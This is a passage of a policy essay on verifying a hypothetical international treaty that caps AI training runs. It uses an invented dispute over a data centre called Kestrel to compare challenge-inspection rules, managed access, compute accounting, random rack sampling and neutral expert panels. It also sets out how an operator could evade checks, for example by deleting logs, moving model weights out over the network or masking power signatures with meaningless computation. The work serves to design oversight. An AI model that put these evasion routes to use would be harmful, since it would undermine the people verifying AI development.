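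Excluding the disputing states would not fix the rule by itself. If both had to stand aside, a two-member council would have nobody left to approve the inspection. If only the accused stood aside, the accuser would decide alone. Letting inspections go ahead unless the council voted to stop them would work, but with both states excluded from the vote, each would have an automatic right to inspect the other. The draft's cap of 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country would then be the main protection against harassment. The United States and Russia had a similar arrangement for declared bases under the New START treaty of 2010, which allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year and required no vote.

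The version on the website for the book If Anyone Builds It avoids the veto because its 15-member council decides by majority. *Article III* gives each member one vote and does not bar a state from voting on its own case, so in a dispute between the United States and China, their votes would cancel out and the other 13 members would decide.

The drafts leave some doubt about what counts as a majority. Article X of *If Anyone Builds It* requires "a majority of the Executive Council", which suggests 8 of 15, but Article III refers to a majority of members "present and voting". On that reading, 6 votes could be enough if only the quorum of 10 attended and everyone voted, and fewer if some abstained. Neither draft sets a clear deadline for the vote. The website version provides for a vote on matters of substance if the council has not reached consensus within 24 hours, but the clause is among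 the rules for the Technical Secretariat and may not apply to inspections.

Both drafts give the inspected state 24 hours to admit the inspectors once the council has called for an inspection. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. That could stop someone from taking storage drives off the site, but not from deleting files inside the building. Both drafts also require the inspected state to approve the inspectors. The technical staff are supposed to keep lists of approved people, but neither draft covers what happens if the inspected state strikes names off, which a state that lost the vote might do to block the inspection.

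### The Kestrel request under each rule

To compare the rules, suppose the Kestrel treaty has a council of 41 members, including both disputing states. Of the other 39, 17 want the inspection, 12 oppose it and 10 would rather stay out of the dispute. The table adapts each rule to this council. The test ban treaty's 30 votes out of 51 becomes 25 out of 41, and the Iran deal's 5 out of 8 becomes 26 out of 41. Where the disputing states may vote, the rival votes for the inspection and Kestrel's government votes against it.

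| Rule | Votes needed | Do the disputing states vote? | If the 10 neutral members abstain | If they support the inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 31 to stop it | No | Goes ahead: 12 votes to stop | Goes ahead |
| Test ban treaty | 25 to approve it | No | Blocked: 17 votes in favour | Goes ahead: 27 in favour |
| Iran deal | 26 to approve it | Yes | Blocked: 18 in favour | Goes ahead: 28 in favour |
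| Website draft, majority of all members | 21 to approve it | Yes | Blocked: 18 in favour | Goes ahead: 28 in favour |
| Website draft, majority of members voting | More for than against | Yes | Goes ahead: 18 to 13 | Goes ahead: 28 to 13 |
| MIRI draft | Consensus | Yes | Blocked by Kestrel's government | Blocked by Kestrel's government |

More members want the inspection than oppose it, but if the 10 neutral members abstain, it goes ahead under only two of the rules. If all 10 joined the opponents instead, it would still go ahead under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, because only 22 members would vote to stop it and 31 votes are required. Under the majority-of-voters rule, the rival would in that case lose by 18 to 23.

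If the inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it, Kestrel's government would have to persuade 31 governments to call the request frivolous, abusive or clearly out of scope. Under most of the rules that require a vote to approve the inspection, it could instead ask worried governments to abstain, which they could do without giving a reason. They might abstain because they privately accept the security designation or because they want to keep buying chips or weapons from Kestrel's government. An approval vote can therefore give the designation political influence over whether the inspection goes ahead, even if the treaty gives it no legal force.

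### Protection from abuse against speed

The best argument for an approval vote is that an inspection can do damage even if it finds nothing. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. A government aware of that case would want other states to examine the motives of a rival requesting an inspection before inspectors entered a campus with a secret hall. An approval vote can keep inspectors out altogether, whereas managed access only limits what they can see, takes time to negotiate and may protect secrets imperfectly.

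A rival could also use inspections to disrupt a competitor, timing its request to coincide with a product launch. If inspectors required the developer to halt Halls 1 to 3 for a day, and chips rented for $2 an hour each, the lost computing would be worth about $2.3 million. The test ban treaty's penalties would not cover this loss, because they charge the requesting state only for the Secretariat's preparations. The Chemical Weapons Convention's broader phrase, "any of the financial implications", might cover it.

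An approval vote can also strengthen a justified request. If 30 states have voted for an inspection, the inspected state cannot easily dismiss it as one enemy's campaign, and it suffers more politically if it turns the inspectors away. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board put some of this pressure on North Korea when it backed inspections there in 1993, although that did not get the inspectors in.

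A stopping vote is faster. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can set out while the council is still meeting, and the inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. A stopping vote also makes it harder for a powerful state to rely on its allies to block an inspection. At Kestrel, 20 friendly or frightened governments could defeat the request under an ordinary majority rule just by abstaining. Even if the other 19 uninvolved members all supported the request, it would have only 20 votes, including the rival's own. Under the convention's rule, those 20 governments could not stop the inspection even if they all voted against it.

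For a treaty that limits training runs, letting an inspection go ahead unless the council votes to stop it looks better than requiring the council's approval. The main weakness of a stopping vote is that it might let malicious requests through, but a treaty can deal with those in other ways, such as an annual cap on requests, compensation for the operator and managed access to secret halls. The main weaknesses of an approval vote are delay and political protection for the accused, and no later procedure can recover logs that the operator deleted while the council was debating. However, governments with secret facilities may refuse to join a treaty with a stopping vote because it gives them so little control over inspections.

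### How negotiators chose between them

The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule was a compromise. In 1984, the United States proposed short-notice inspections that the inspected state could not refuse. The Soviet Union resisted, then accepted mandatory challenge inspections in 1987. By 1991, the United States had become more worried about its own secret sites and wanted more freedom to protect them. Some other governments, including China's, wanted the council to screen requests. The final text let the council reject abusive requests but made rejection very difficult, and it addressed most secrecy concerns through managed access.

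The same argument came up again in the test ban talks, where negotiators called an approval vote a "green light" and a stopping vote a "red light". The United States had favoured a stopping vote. China wanted inspections to need the approval of two thirds of the council, or 34 members. The chairman's draft of June 1996 required a simple majority, or 26, and the two governments settled on 30 that August. Both governments would have to agree to an AI treaty, and China's position in both negotiations suggests that it would press for an approval vote again. The United States might object less strongly than it did in 1996, since it now has many large AI data centres to protect.

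Negotiators on the Biological Weapons Convention tried to combine the two rules. The convention has no inspectors, and from 1995 to 2001 its members worked on a protocol to add them. The American drug industry feared for its trade secrets and wanted approval votes. In 2001 the Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, presented a compromise text. Investigations in the field, such as those into a suspicious outbreak, would generally go ahead unless the council voted to stop them, but investigators would need the council's approval to enter a particular facility. Despite the approval vote for facilities, the United States rejected the protocol in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

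A Kestrel treaty could divide the campus in a similar way, with a stopping vote for Halls 1 to 3 and an approval vote for Hall 4. The rival would get into four fifths of the campus quickly, and the government would keep some political protection for its defence work. But this would give every government a reason to designate more halls, and a developer could hide a forbidden run in Hall 4. The treaty could reduce that risk by having inspectors seal Hall 4's logs and network links on the first day, before the council votes on whether they may examine them.

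## Inspecting a facility that the state calls secret

Suppose the council does not stop the inspection and a team sets out for Kestrel. The government still says Hall 4 is secret. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules, it could now negotiate over what the inspectors see there.

### From the airport to the fence

The Director-General picks the team from the organisation's inspectors and must leave out citizens of either disputing state. For a site that the inspected state has never declared under the treaty, the table gives the deadline for each step in hours after the team arrives at the point of entry. It follows Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention and a timetable in the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006).

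| Hour | Latest time for each step |
|---|---|
| −12 | The Director-General tells the inspected state which site the team will visit |
| 0 | The team lands and hands over its mandate |
| 12 | The inspected state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | The inspected state accepts the requested boundary or proposes another |
| 36 | The team reaches the boundary and takes over the monitoring of exits |
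| 108 | Inspectors enter the site |
| 192 | The inspection ends, unless the inspected state agrees to extend it |

The procedure can take eight and a half days from the first notice to the end of the inspection, and inspectors spend at most 84 hours of that time inside.

Kestrel's government could not use the boundary talks to exclude Hall 4, because any boundary it proposes must contain the whole requested area. It could only move the boundary outwards, and it might want to, since inspectors may work in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the boundary and a more distant one would keep their instruments away from the hall. If the two sides cannot agree, the team travels to the government's proposed boundary and talks continue there for up to 72 hours. If they still disagree, the government's boundary stands.

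While they wait to be let in, the inspectors at the boundary may photograph traffic, search departing trucks on negotiated terms and point monitoring instruments inwards. At Kestrel, they could film the coolers on the roof of Hall 4 in infrared to estimate how hard the hall was running.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on monitoring exits suit chemicals better than data. Until the inspection team arrives, the inspected state watches its own gates, which the OPCW considers "utterly lacking in credibility", according to *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002). Even after the team takes over, it may not search departing staff or their private cars. An engineer could therefore carry a model's weights out in a coat pocket, which nobody could do with a tonne of nerve agent. The operator could also send the weights over a network link, which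 would take less than three minutes for a two-terabyte model at 100 gigabits per second. An AI treaty would have to treat network links as exits and let inspectors monitor them from the first hour.

The wait of up to 108 hours gives the government time to find out who owns the site, obtain a usable map and put away unrelated secrets. Tucker reports that the US Department of Defense regards the full 108 hours as an absolute right, although others dispute this. Private ownership can add a step. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, a private American site has four hours to consent to a challenge inspection. If it does not, the government seeks a criminal warrant, whose terms may limit what the inspectors can do. (American law also lets the president refuse such inspections.) If Kestrel's country had similar rules,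 the developer could slow the inspection of Halls 1 to 3 even if the government wanted to cooperate.

Inspectors can start work sooner at sites that a state has already declared. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's timetable, they start work at a declared site by hour 27 if the government accepts the requested boundary, or by hour 39 if the inspectors accept a different one. An AI treaty that required every large data centre to register could put Kestrel on this faster schedule. The operator would still have more than a day to delete its logs, so the duty to preserve records would have to begin when notice is given.

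### Protecting a secret without proving that it is one

In a briefing before the inspectors enter, the government may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. It can do this without proof or anyone's agreement. Paragraphs 41, 42 and 49 of Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention then set out its obligations to the inspectors.

Under paragraph 41, the state must allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account its constitutional rules on property and searches. It may take whatever measures are necessary to protect national security, but it may not use this right to conceal a violation. If it gives less than full access, paragraph 42 requires it to make every reasonable effort to clear up the suspicion by other means. Under paragraph 49, it must also make every reasonable effort to show the inspectors that any building,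 container or object they could not fully examine has nothing to do with the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, for example, or let them look into a room from the doorway.

Under the convention, therefore, no one rules on whether a designation is valid. Whether Hall 4 is a real intelligence site or a sham, the government must give the inspectors some other proof that the hall has not carried out a forbidden run. This spares the inspectors a dispute over the designation that they would have little chance of winning.

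The ban on concealing a violation is hard to enforce, though, because inspectors can't tell whether a closed area hides a violation without entering it. The state also only has to make an effort to provide a substitute for access, even if the effort fails, so it could offer one poor substitute after another until the 84 hours ran out. The text also doesn't settle who decides when the state and the inspectors disagree over a protective measure. Tucker writes that the state can use a managed access technique only if the inspectors agree to it, but paragraph 48 gives the state a right to protect sensitive installations, and Part X names nobody to break a deadlock.

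The inspectors' main recourse in such a deadlock is their report, which must describe how much access they got and how far it allowed them to do their job. A preliminary version is due within 72 hours of their return to headquarters, and the final one within 30 days of the inspection. The council then considers whether a violation has occurred. If the government had kept Hall 4 shut and offered no alternative, the inspectors would report this, and other states could decide for themselves what the refusal meant.

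An AI treaty could copy these three paragraphs almost word for word, but not the list of protective measures in paragraph 48. That list allows a state to cover computers, log off computer systems and turn off devices that display data. Computers are usually incidental in a chemical plant, but they are what inspectors come to a data centre to examine, so a government that used all these measures would leave the inspectors with little to see.

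### British trials and an exercise on paper

Britain tested managed access at its own military sites. It began practice inspections in the late 1980s, while governments were still negotiating the convention. In 2002 John R. Walker, a British Foreign Office official, presented the lessons of trials at government facilities to a workshop, whose proceedings Tucker edited. One lesson was that inspectors can have some form of access to any building, however sensitive. Walker added that access should be limited and that the site must prepare carefully.

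Another lesson was that staff who did not know an answer did better to find it out than to guess. When hosts seemed too helpful, the inspectors suspected that they were being steered. In one British exercise, the person playing the requesting state's observer had orders to gather intelligence, so the hosts confined him to a small room. He called a press conference and accused them of hiding essential information. Kestrel's government would face the same choice about whether to restrict the engineer its rival has named as observer. It may refuse the observer, but the final report will mention the refusal.

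The trials are good evidence against a government's claim that it cannot let anyone into Hall 4 on any terms, but weaker evidence that inspectors would learn enough once inside. The British government was testing its own sites, and none of the inspectors came from a hostile state. Tucker also notes that trial inspections in several countries used teams of only about ten people, while a large site might need many more. And a look through a doorway, which is enough to show that a room contains no chemical reactor, would not show inspectors what a rack of chips is computing.

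The workshop, which the Monterey Institute of International Studies held in Washington in May 2002 with 28 experts from eight countries, also worked through a hypothetical inspection. In the scenario, the United States suspects a fictional country, D.I.R.E., of making chemical weapons at a 700-acre industrial complex with about 50 structures. D.I.R.E. makes the 30 inspectors wait the full 108 hours before letting them in, and by then it has sent the workers home. Its officials say this will make access easier, but the inspectors lose time because nobody can find the keys to several buildings.

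The hardest dispute arises at a research laboratory that does confidential government work. D.I.R.E. lets the inspectors into 5 of the laboratory's 15 rooms, which they must choose at random by number. All five are empty and dimly lit. On the way out, the team leader notices what looks like a high-security area down a hallway and asks to see it. The officials refuse because it was not one of the rooms drawn.

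If a single room held the evidence, a random selection of five rooms would have had a one in three chance of including it. Several participants thought the inspectors should not have accepted the offer. They argued that random choice works best when the spaces look alike and serve the same purpose, as in a row of storage bunkers. In a laboratory with different kinds of rooms, the inspectors should first have walked through the whole building with the doors open and then picked five rooms to examine closely. The racks in a data hall are more like the bunkers, but a walk through Hall 4 would still show whether one corner had different cables or its own locked cage.

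D.I.R.E. also refuses to let the team sample some drums of waste. It offers waste water instead, and insists on software that hides part of the results. The inspectors end up with some access to every structure, which is consistent with the British trials. They find no banned chemicals but still have unanswered questions. D.I.R.E. tells the council that the request was abusive and demands compensation.

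The participants did not treat such an outcome as a failure. They thought a violator would almost certainly keep inspectors away from conclusive evidence, because refusing access would harm it less than being exposed. Inspectors could realistically hope for at most what the participants called a "whiff of cordite", a hint of a violation. The participants also noted that the OPCW did not recruit experts in forensic computing. An AI inspectorate would need many such experts, and both governments would have to be willing to let them near a secret system.

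### Iraq's sensitive and presidential sites

Inspectors in Iraq had to deal with sites that the state called secret. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The council had given UNSCOM a right to immediate and unrestricted access, but in the first half of 1996 Iraq kept UNSCOM's inspectors out of several sites belonging to the Republican Guard and the security services.

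That June, UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, and Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, agreed on rules for "sensitive sites". Iraq could declare a site sensitive when inspectors arrived. The inspectors could then surround it, but only four of them would go in at first, to see whether the site held anything relevant to their work. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the rules did not require anyone to decide whether Iraq was right to call a site sensitive.

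The rules got inspectors into some sites, but they also gave Iraq a reason to label sites sensitive and a chance to delay. In September 1997, inspectors waiting outside a sensitive site filmed Iraqi guards moving files, burning papers and tipping ash into a river. By the end of that year, Iraq was refusing all entry to another category, the presidential sites.

After the United States threatened to bomb Iraq, Secretary-General Kofi Annan flew to Baghdad. On 23 February 1998 he and Aziz signed a memorandum whose annex lists eight presidential sites (United Nations, 1998). According to the journal Disarmament Diplomacy, the agreement had "almost certainly averted" military strikes. A survey team found that the sites, which were palace compounds, covered 31.5 square kilometres in all and contained about 1,058 structures (United Nations, 1998). The largest covered about 17 square kilometres.

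In the memorandum, Iraq again promised unrestricted access, and UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's legitimate concerns about national security, sovereignty and dignity. The United Nations and Iraq agreed on special procedures for both first and later visits to the eight sites. A Special Group of weapons experts and senior diplomats whom Annan appointed would enter the sites. The diplomats would observe how the experts behaved and how Iraq treated them. The Security Council endorsed the memorandum on 2 March and asked for detailed procedures, according to the United Nations' *Letter Dated 9 March 1998 from the Secretary-General* (1998).

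The first visits ran from 26 March to 2 April, according to the group's head (Dhanapala, 1998, *Report of the Special Group established for entries into Iraqi presidential sites*). Seventy-one experts and 20 diplomats took part, according to an Associated Press report in the Minnesota Daily. The aim was to survey the sites and uphold the principle of access to every site. The group found no trace of banned weapons. Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy chairman, said he had not expected to find any, because Iraq had known about the visits in advance. Iraq had a month to prepare. All the sites had "undergone extensive evacuation", according to an account published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The buildings outside Baghdad were largely empty and contained no documents or computers.

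The arrangement broke down within the year. Iraq stopped cooperating with new inspections in August and with all of UNSCOM's work at the end of October. It relented in November under another threat of bombing. In December, citing the 1996 rules, it offered to admit only four inspectors to an office of the ruling Ba'ath Party in Baghdad, and the team left without entering. Richard Butler, by then UNSCOM's chairman, reported that Iraq was not cooperating fully. The inspectors withdrew, and on 16 December the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes. Scher and colleagues cite this campaign, Operation Desert Fox, as a precedent for using force against a state that defies inspectors. The campaign also left Iraq without UN weapons inspections for almost four years.

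Iraq did obstruct inspectors, but it was hiding less than its conduct suggested, and several governments drew the wrong conclusion. In 2004 a US-led survey group, which Duelfer also headed, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. The group found no credible sign that Iraq had resumed production. Iraq had other reasons to keep inspectors out of its palaces and security offices, including protecting its leader and keeping out spies. The American newspaper reports of 1999 partly confirmed its fear of spies.

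The eight visits established a right to enter but produced almost no evidence, because they came a month after the agreement. Kestrel's rival could make the same mistake if it spent weeks negotiating a dignified entry to Hall 4 without first securing the records. Iraq was also a defeated country under sanctions, and the Security Council had ordered it to open every site. The United States or China would be in a much stronger position to refuse.

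### Managed access in Hall 4

At Kestrel, the inspectors want to know whether Hall 4 was used in a training run above 10^24 FLOP between 2 and 11 March. The government wants to hide how the armed forces use the hall. It could start by logging off the operators' consoles, covering screens and labels, and removing papers, while leaving the racks and cables in view.

The inspectors could then count the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical counts require access but no new technology. Since the chips sit inside closed servers, inspectors would count the servers and open a few at random. They need the total to estimate how much computing the hall could have done, and every later check depends on it. The number may itself be secret, but withholding it would make almost any substitute for full access useless,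 so a treaty should not let states keep it secret.

Power readings can set a tighter limit. At the 40 per cent rate assumed earlier, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours. The campus drew 80 megawatts for 60,000 chips, or 1.33 kilowatts per chip with cooling. The run would therefore have used about 930 megawatt-hours, an average of 4.3 megawatts over nine days. If Hall 4's meter showed an average of only 2 megawatts in that period, the hall could not have done the whole run at that rate. If it showed 16 megawatts, which is full load, the reading would not rule out the run. The electricity company's records would not show Hall 4's use separately, because the four halls share a power line. The inspectors would need readings from the hall's own meter, which the operator could have altered.

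Network readings and an inspection of the cables would show whether Hall 4 could have joined a campus-wide run, while revealing little about the defence work. They would not rule out that Hall 4 did the whole run alone.

To close that gap, the government could account for how the hall's chips were used. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors verify the entries, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Hall 4 had 12,000 chips for 216 hours, or about 2.6 million chip-hours. At the 40 per cent rate, a forbidden run needs 700,000 of them, so the government would have to account for at least 73 per cent of the total. This rises to 89 per cent if the chips could have run at full speed. For the whole campus, it is nearly 95 per cent at the 40 per cent rate. The operator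 of a larger site has to account for a larger share of its chip-hours because a forbidden run uses a smaller share of them.

The government might reach 73 per cent without opening its most sensitive files if much of the hall's work was routine. But somebody would have to check the entries, because an entry such as "processed satellite images, 400,000 chip-hours" is easy to invent.

### Choosing racks at random

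With a few hundred racks in the hall and only 84 hours, the inspectors may have to check a sample. If a share p of the racks is misused and the inspectors pick n of them at random, the chance that they pick at least one misused rack is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

To have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one misused rack in a random sample, inspectors must check at least ln(0.1) / ln(1 − p) racks, where p is the share of racks that are misused. They need to check 22 racks if 10 per cent are misused, and 230 if 1 per cent are.

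The formula assumes a very large number of racks. In a smaller hall, each rack the inspectors clear leaves fewer places to hide the misused ones, so they need a smaller sample. If each rack holds 32 chips, Hall 4 has 375 racks. The table gives the exact sample size for 375 racks and the time the misused racks would need to pass the threshold at the 40 per cent rate.

| Misused racks in Hall 4 | Chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Racks to check for a 90% chance |
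|---|---|---|---|
| 375 (all) | 12,000 | 2.4 days | 1 |
| 102 (27%) | 3,264 | 9 days | 8 |
| 38 (10%) | 1,216 | 24 days | 21 |
| 4 (1%) | 128 | 228 days | 164 |

A run that finished within the nine suspicious days would have needed at least 102 racks, and a random sample of eight racks would probably have included at least one of them. Inspectors need large samples only to catch slow violations, which they could also catch by returning every few months.

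The operator must not be able to react to the draw. Scheduling software can move a job from one rack to another within minutes, so the inspectors would have to draw the rack numbers themselves and cut off the chosen racks from the network at once. They would also have to do this while the run was under way, because if it ended on 11 March and they arrived in April, every rack in the hall might be doing only permitted work by then.

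A more basic difficulty is that inspectors cannot recognise a misused rack by looking at it. The same chips and cabling can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one, and the rack is hot and noisy either way. Only the software and the data in memory differ. The operator could display these on a screen, but inspectors would have to trust the operator's display. To check for themselves, they would have to read the code or the memory, which might reveal what the agency is looking for in its intercepted messages.

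Measurements from outside the facility do not solve the problem. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to classify jobs by power consumption if a state was trying to deceive the inspectors. An operator could, for instance, run meaningless calculations to smooth out the dips in power use that help identify a job. Scher and Thiergart think classification might work if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they could then learn how each kind of job appears from outside. The government wants to avoid giving that access, unless an information barrier can reduce the result to a yes or no.

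Random checks are therefore most useful for things that people can see, such as undeclared chips, broken seals and unauthorised cables. A treaty can make use of such checks by limiting how chips are cabled together. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between them. The slow links could carry the text that a finished model produces, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange in training. According to the table's last row, a single group would need 228 days to pass the threshold. Inspectors who checked the cables twice a year could be fairly confident that Hall 4 had not passed it, without reading any of its code. Better methods for training over slow links would weaken the limit, and it would provide no evidence about the run in March.

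To check past work, the inspectors could sample entries from the register at random, instead of sampling racks, and ask to have part of each job rerun to see whether it gave the recorded result. Both governments would have to trust the computers that reran the jobs. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order", and Kestrel's government would be least willing to use it for military jobs.

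### Access under the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft's 24-hour deadline would get inspectors inside sooner than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows up to 120 hours from the notice. But both the requesting state and the inspected state must approve the inspectors, which could use up the time saved. The draft does not bar citizens of the two states from the team, so an American could inspect a Chinese military site if China agreed. The parties could prevent disputes over who inspects by fixing their lists of inspectors in advance and forbidding changes once a request has arrived.

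Under Article VII of the draft, a sensitive facility might have more automated monitoring, fewer opportunities for foreign inspectors to enter and stricter security rules when they do. Scher and colleagues say this would make the agreement easier for armed forces and intelligence agencies to accept, but they admit that different rules for different sites could hurt the agreement if states saw them as unfair. A state with many military data centres would benefit more than one whose chips are mostly commercial, and every state would have a reason to call its sites sensitive, as Iraq did.

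The lighter regime has an advantage over managed access because the technical body would design it before a dispute began. If Hall 4 had had a sealed power meter and a network monitor since the treaty took effect, the inspectors would already have trustworthy readings for 2 to 11 March. Under the convention's procedure, they would have to negotiate for whatever readings the operator had kept.

Article VII also addresses governments that offer one inadequate substitute after another. If the technical body finds that its methods cannot give enough assurance about some chips, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors or instruments must confirm that they stay off. Kestrel's government could still keep the inspectors from learning what Hall 4 does, but it might have to shut the hall down, which gives it a strong reason to propose a check that works. The rule would be hard to apply to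 the most powerful states, since each council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

The draft gives much weaker protection to what inspectors do see. Article X requires them to take "absolute care" with sensitive information and to pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. But the same article requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, including inspection results, unfiltered. If Kestrel were in either country, the other would receive everything the technical body learned about Hall 4, and the host government could keep secret only what the inspectors' instruments had not recorded.

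## Using a neutral technical panel

Managed access could leave the inspectors at Kestrel with a count of Hall 4's chips, some power readings and a register of jobs that nobody outside the government has checked. Checking the register requires examining the secret jobs, which the government will not let its rival do. The two states could give the task to a neutral technical panel, a few experts independent of both, who would report only the answer to an agreed question. The panel would gather its own information, whereas the expert group that the OPCW can set up during clarification works from information already available.

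### The question for Hall 4

A panel can settle questions of measurable fact, such as whether the chips in Hall 4 carried out more than 10^24 operations of training on one model in early March, even if the answer is hard to find. Engineers have no special knowledge of whether the hall's work is vital to national security, because that depends on what the government fears and which risks it will accept. If the panel ruled that an intelligence programme was unimportant, the government would reject the ruling and probably the panel's other findings too. It is for arbitrators to decide whether the treaty's exemption covers the hall, because that is a legal question.

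A training threshold also lets the panel avoid arguing about what is dangerous. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that inspectors of chemical plants ask whether a substance is present, while AI inspectors may have to ask whether a capability is dangerous. A panel applying a training threshold would count operations, which is closer to what chemical inspectors do.

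The question for Hall 4 could read:

> 1. Between noon on 2 March and noon on 11 March, did the chips in Hall 4 carry out more than 10^24 FLOP of training on any one model?
> 2. If not, did they carry out any training on a model whose total training, at all sites and on all dates, exceeds 10^24 FLOP?
>
> "Training" includes running a model to produce outputs from which it then learns. The panel shall answer each part "yes", "no" or "not established". If it answers "not established", it shall state whether a refusal of access was the reason.

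The definition of training is meant to cover reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the operator adjusts its weights based on the results. The attempts can use more computing than the adjustments, and without the definition an operator could pass them off as ordinary use of a finished model.

Part 2 covers a model that arrives partly trained. The developer could do four fifths of a run in Halls 1 to 3, carry the weights to Hall 4 on a drive and finish there. At the 40 per cent rate assumed earlier, the last fifth of a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 140,000 chip-hours, or 5 per cent of the hall's capacity over those nine days. To rule this out, the government would have to either show where the starting weights of every model trained there came from or account for about 95 per cent of the hall's chip-hours, compared with 73 per cent for part 1. The panel might well answer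 "no" to part 1 and "not established" to part 2, which would still narrow the dispute.

Without the third answer, a panel that lacked enough evidence would have to guess, and its guess might favor a government that had withheld the evidence.

### Who appoints the panel, and who can serve

If both states must approve every member, either can stop the panel from forming. Letting an outside party appoint the members avoids this. The World Bank, for example, can appoint a neutral expert under the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 between India and Pakistan. At Kestrel, the head of the treaty's technical staff could choose five people from a standing list. If he or she missed the deadline, the members would be drawn by lot.

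Arms control treaties offer some precedent for giving hostile cases to an institution. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues analysed 99 verification arrangements in these treaties, using a database from Uppsala University. Institutional bodies run only 21 per cent of all the arrangements but handle 9 of the 13 challenge verifications. However, 13 is a small number, and in bilateral treaties the parties inspect each other in 58 of 61 arrangements. A neutral panel would therefore depart from usual practice in a bilateral treaty between the United States and China.

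The treaty should exclude citizens of both disputing states from the panel, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for inspectors. It should also exclude people who have recently worked for the developer or its competitors. In a dispute between the United States and China, these rules would disqualify a large share of the people who have trained very large models, since most of the companies that train them are in those two countries.

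Pay makes recruitment harder still. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, using the same Uppsala database in April 2026, put the salaries of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior machine learning engineers at the leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also lets staff serve only seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise.

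The gap matters more for a permanent inspectorate than for a panel that meets occasionally. Five engineers hired for six weeks at a rate of $1 million a year each would cost about $580,000, less than Kestrel's chips would bring in over five hours at $2 per chip per hour. A treaty organisation could afford that. It would have more trouble persuading a developer to lend its best engineers for six weeks, and persuading Kestrel's government that the engineers would not take what they learned back to their employer.

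### Clearance, raw data and binding answers

The government will want to vet anyone who enters Hall 4. A security clearance can take months, and a government can refuse one without giving reasons, so requiring clearances effectively gives the government a veto over the panel. Iran used a similar veto against the International Atomic Energy Agency in September 2023, when it withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors. By the agency's count, they made up about a third of its core group in Iran. Iran's inspection agreement allowed it to do this.

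To limit the veto, each state could clear a list of, say, 30 foreign experts when it joined the treaty and replace anyone it later removed. It could not remove anyone while a request was pending. This would work better than vetting people during a dispute, but the requesting state might suspect that an expert had become too close to the government that cleared them. The alternative is to design the checks so that panel members never see anything secret. The government's cleared staff would operate the equipment while the panel watched, and the panel would need to trust the equipment.

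The fewer people see the raw data, the easier it is for the government to agree. Kestrel's government could insist that logs, weights and code stay on the campus, that only the panel or its equipment examine them, and that the rival receive just the answers. It would have reason to put these conditions in writing, because in the Indus case, data that India had given to a neutral expert ended up with a separate court, which India considers illegal. In March 2026, the expert allowed Pakistan to give the court three sets of Indian data from his file, including the logbook of a power station (Permanent Court of Arbitration (2026)). He had invited India to comment and received no reply, and he required the court to keep the data confidential.

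The treaty must also specify whether the panel's answers bind the two states. A binding "no" would protect Kestrel's government from facing the same charge repeatedly, and a binding "yes" would prevent it from arguing about the facts again before arbitrators. But if the checks are unreliable, a binding answer could make a mistake permanent. Until the methods have been tested against determined cheats, it seems wiser to treat an answer as correct unless new evidence contradicts it. The panel could show both states a draft, as the Indus expert plans to do, so that Kestrel's government could remove secrets from the reasoning, but the government should have no right to change the answers.

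A reasonable timetable would give the appointer two days to name the panel and the panel three weeks to answer, with one extension of a week. Three weeks is realistic only if the list of experts, the wording of the question and most of the equipment are ready before the dispute begins.

### The Trilateral Initiative

Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on how to check an object that inspectors may not see. From 1996 to 2002, in a project called the Trilateral Initiative, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency tried to work out how the agency could confirm that plutonium from dismantled weapons had gone into monitored storage. The two countries could not show the weapon parts to international inspectors because the parts' shape, exact mass and composition were secret, and because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to help other countries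 build weapons.

The partners settled on an information barrier, equipment that would measure secret properties inside a closed container and release only agreed answers. It would check three things:

- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Is the plutonium of weapons grade, with no more than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239?
- Is there more of it than an agreed minimum?

A gamma-ray detector would answer the first two questions, because each form of plutonium emits rays at characteristic energies. For the mass, a second detector would count neutrons. Plutonium-240 atoms split spontaneously and release several neutrons at once, so the number of neutrons that arrive together indicates how much plutonium-240 is present. If m is that mass and r is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, the total is roughly

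M = m × (1 + 1/r).

For example, with 120 grams of plutonium-240 and a ratio of 0.06, the container would hold about 2.1 kilograms of plutonium. A computer inside the barrier would calculate this mass and compare it with the minimum. If the minimum were 500 grams, the inspectors would see a green light but would not learn the mass.

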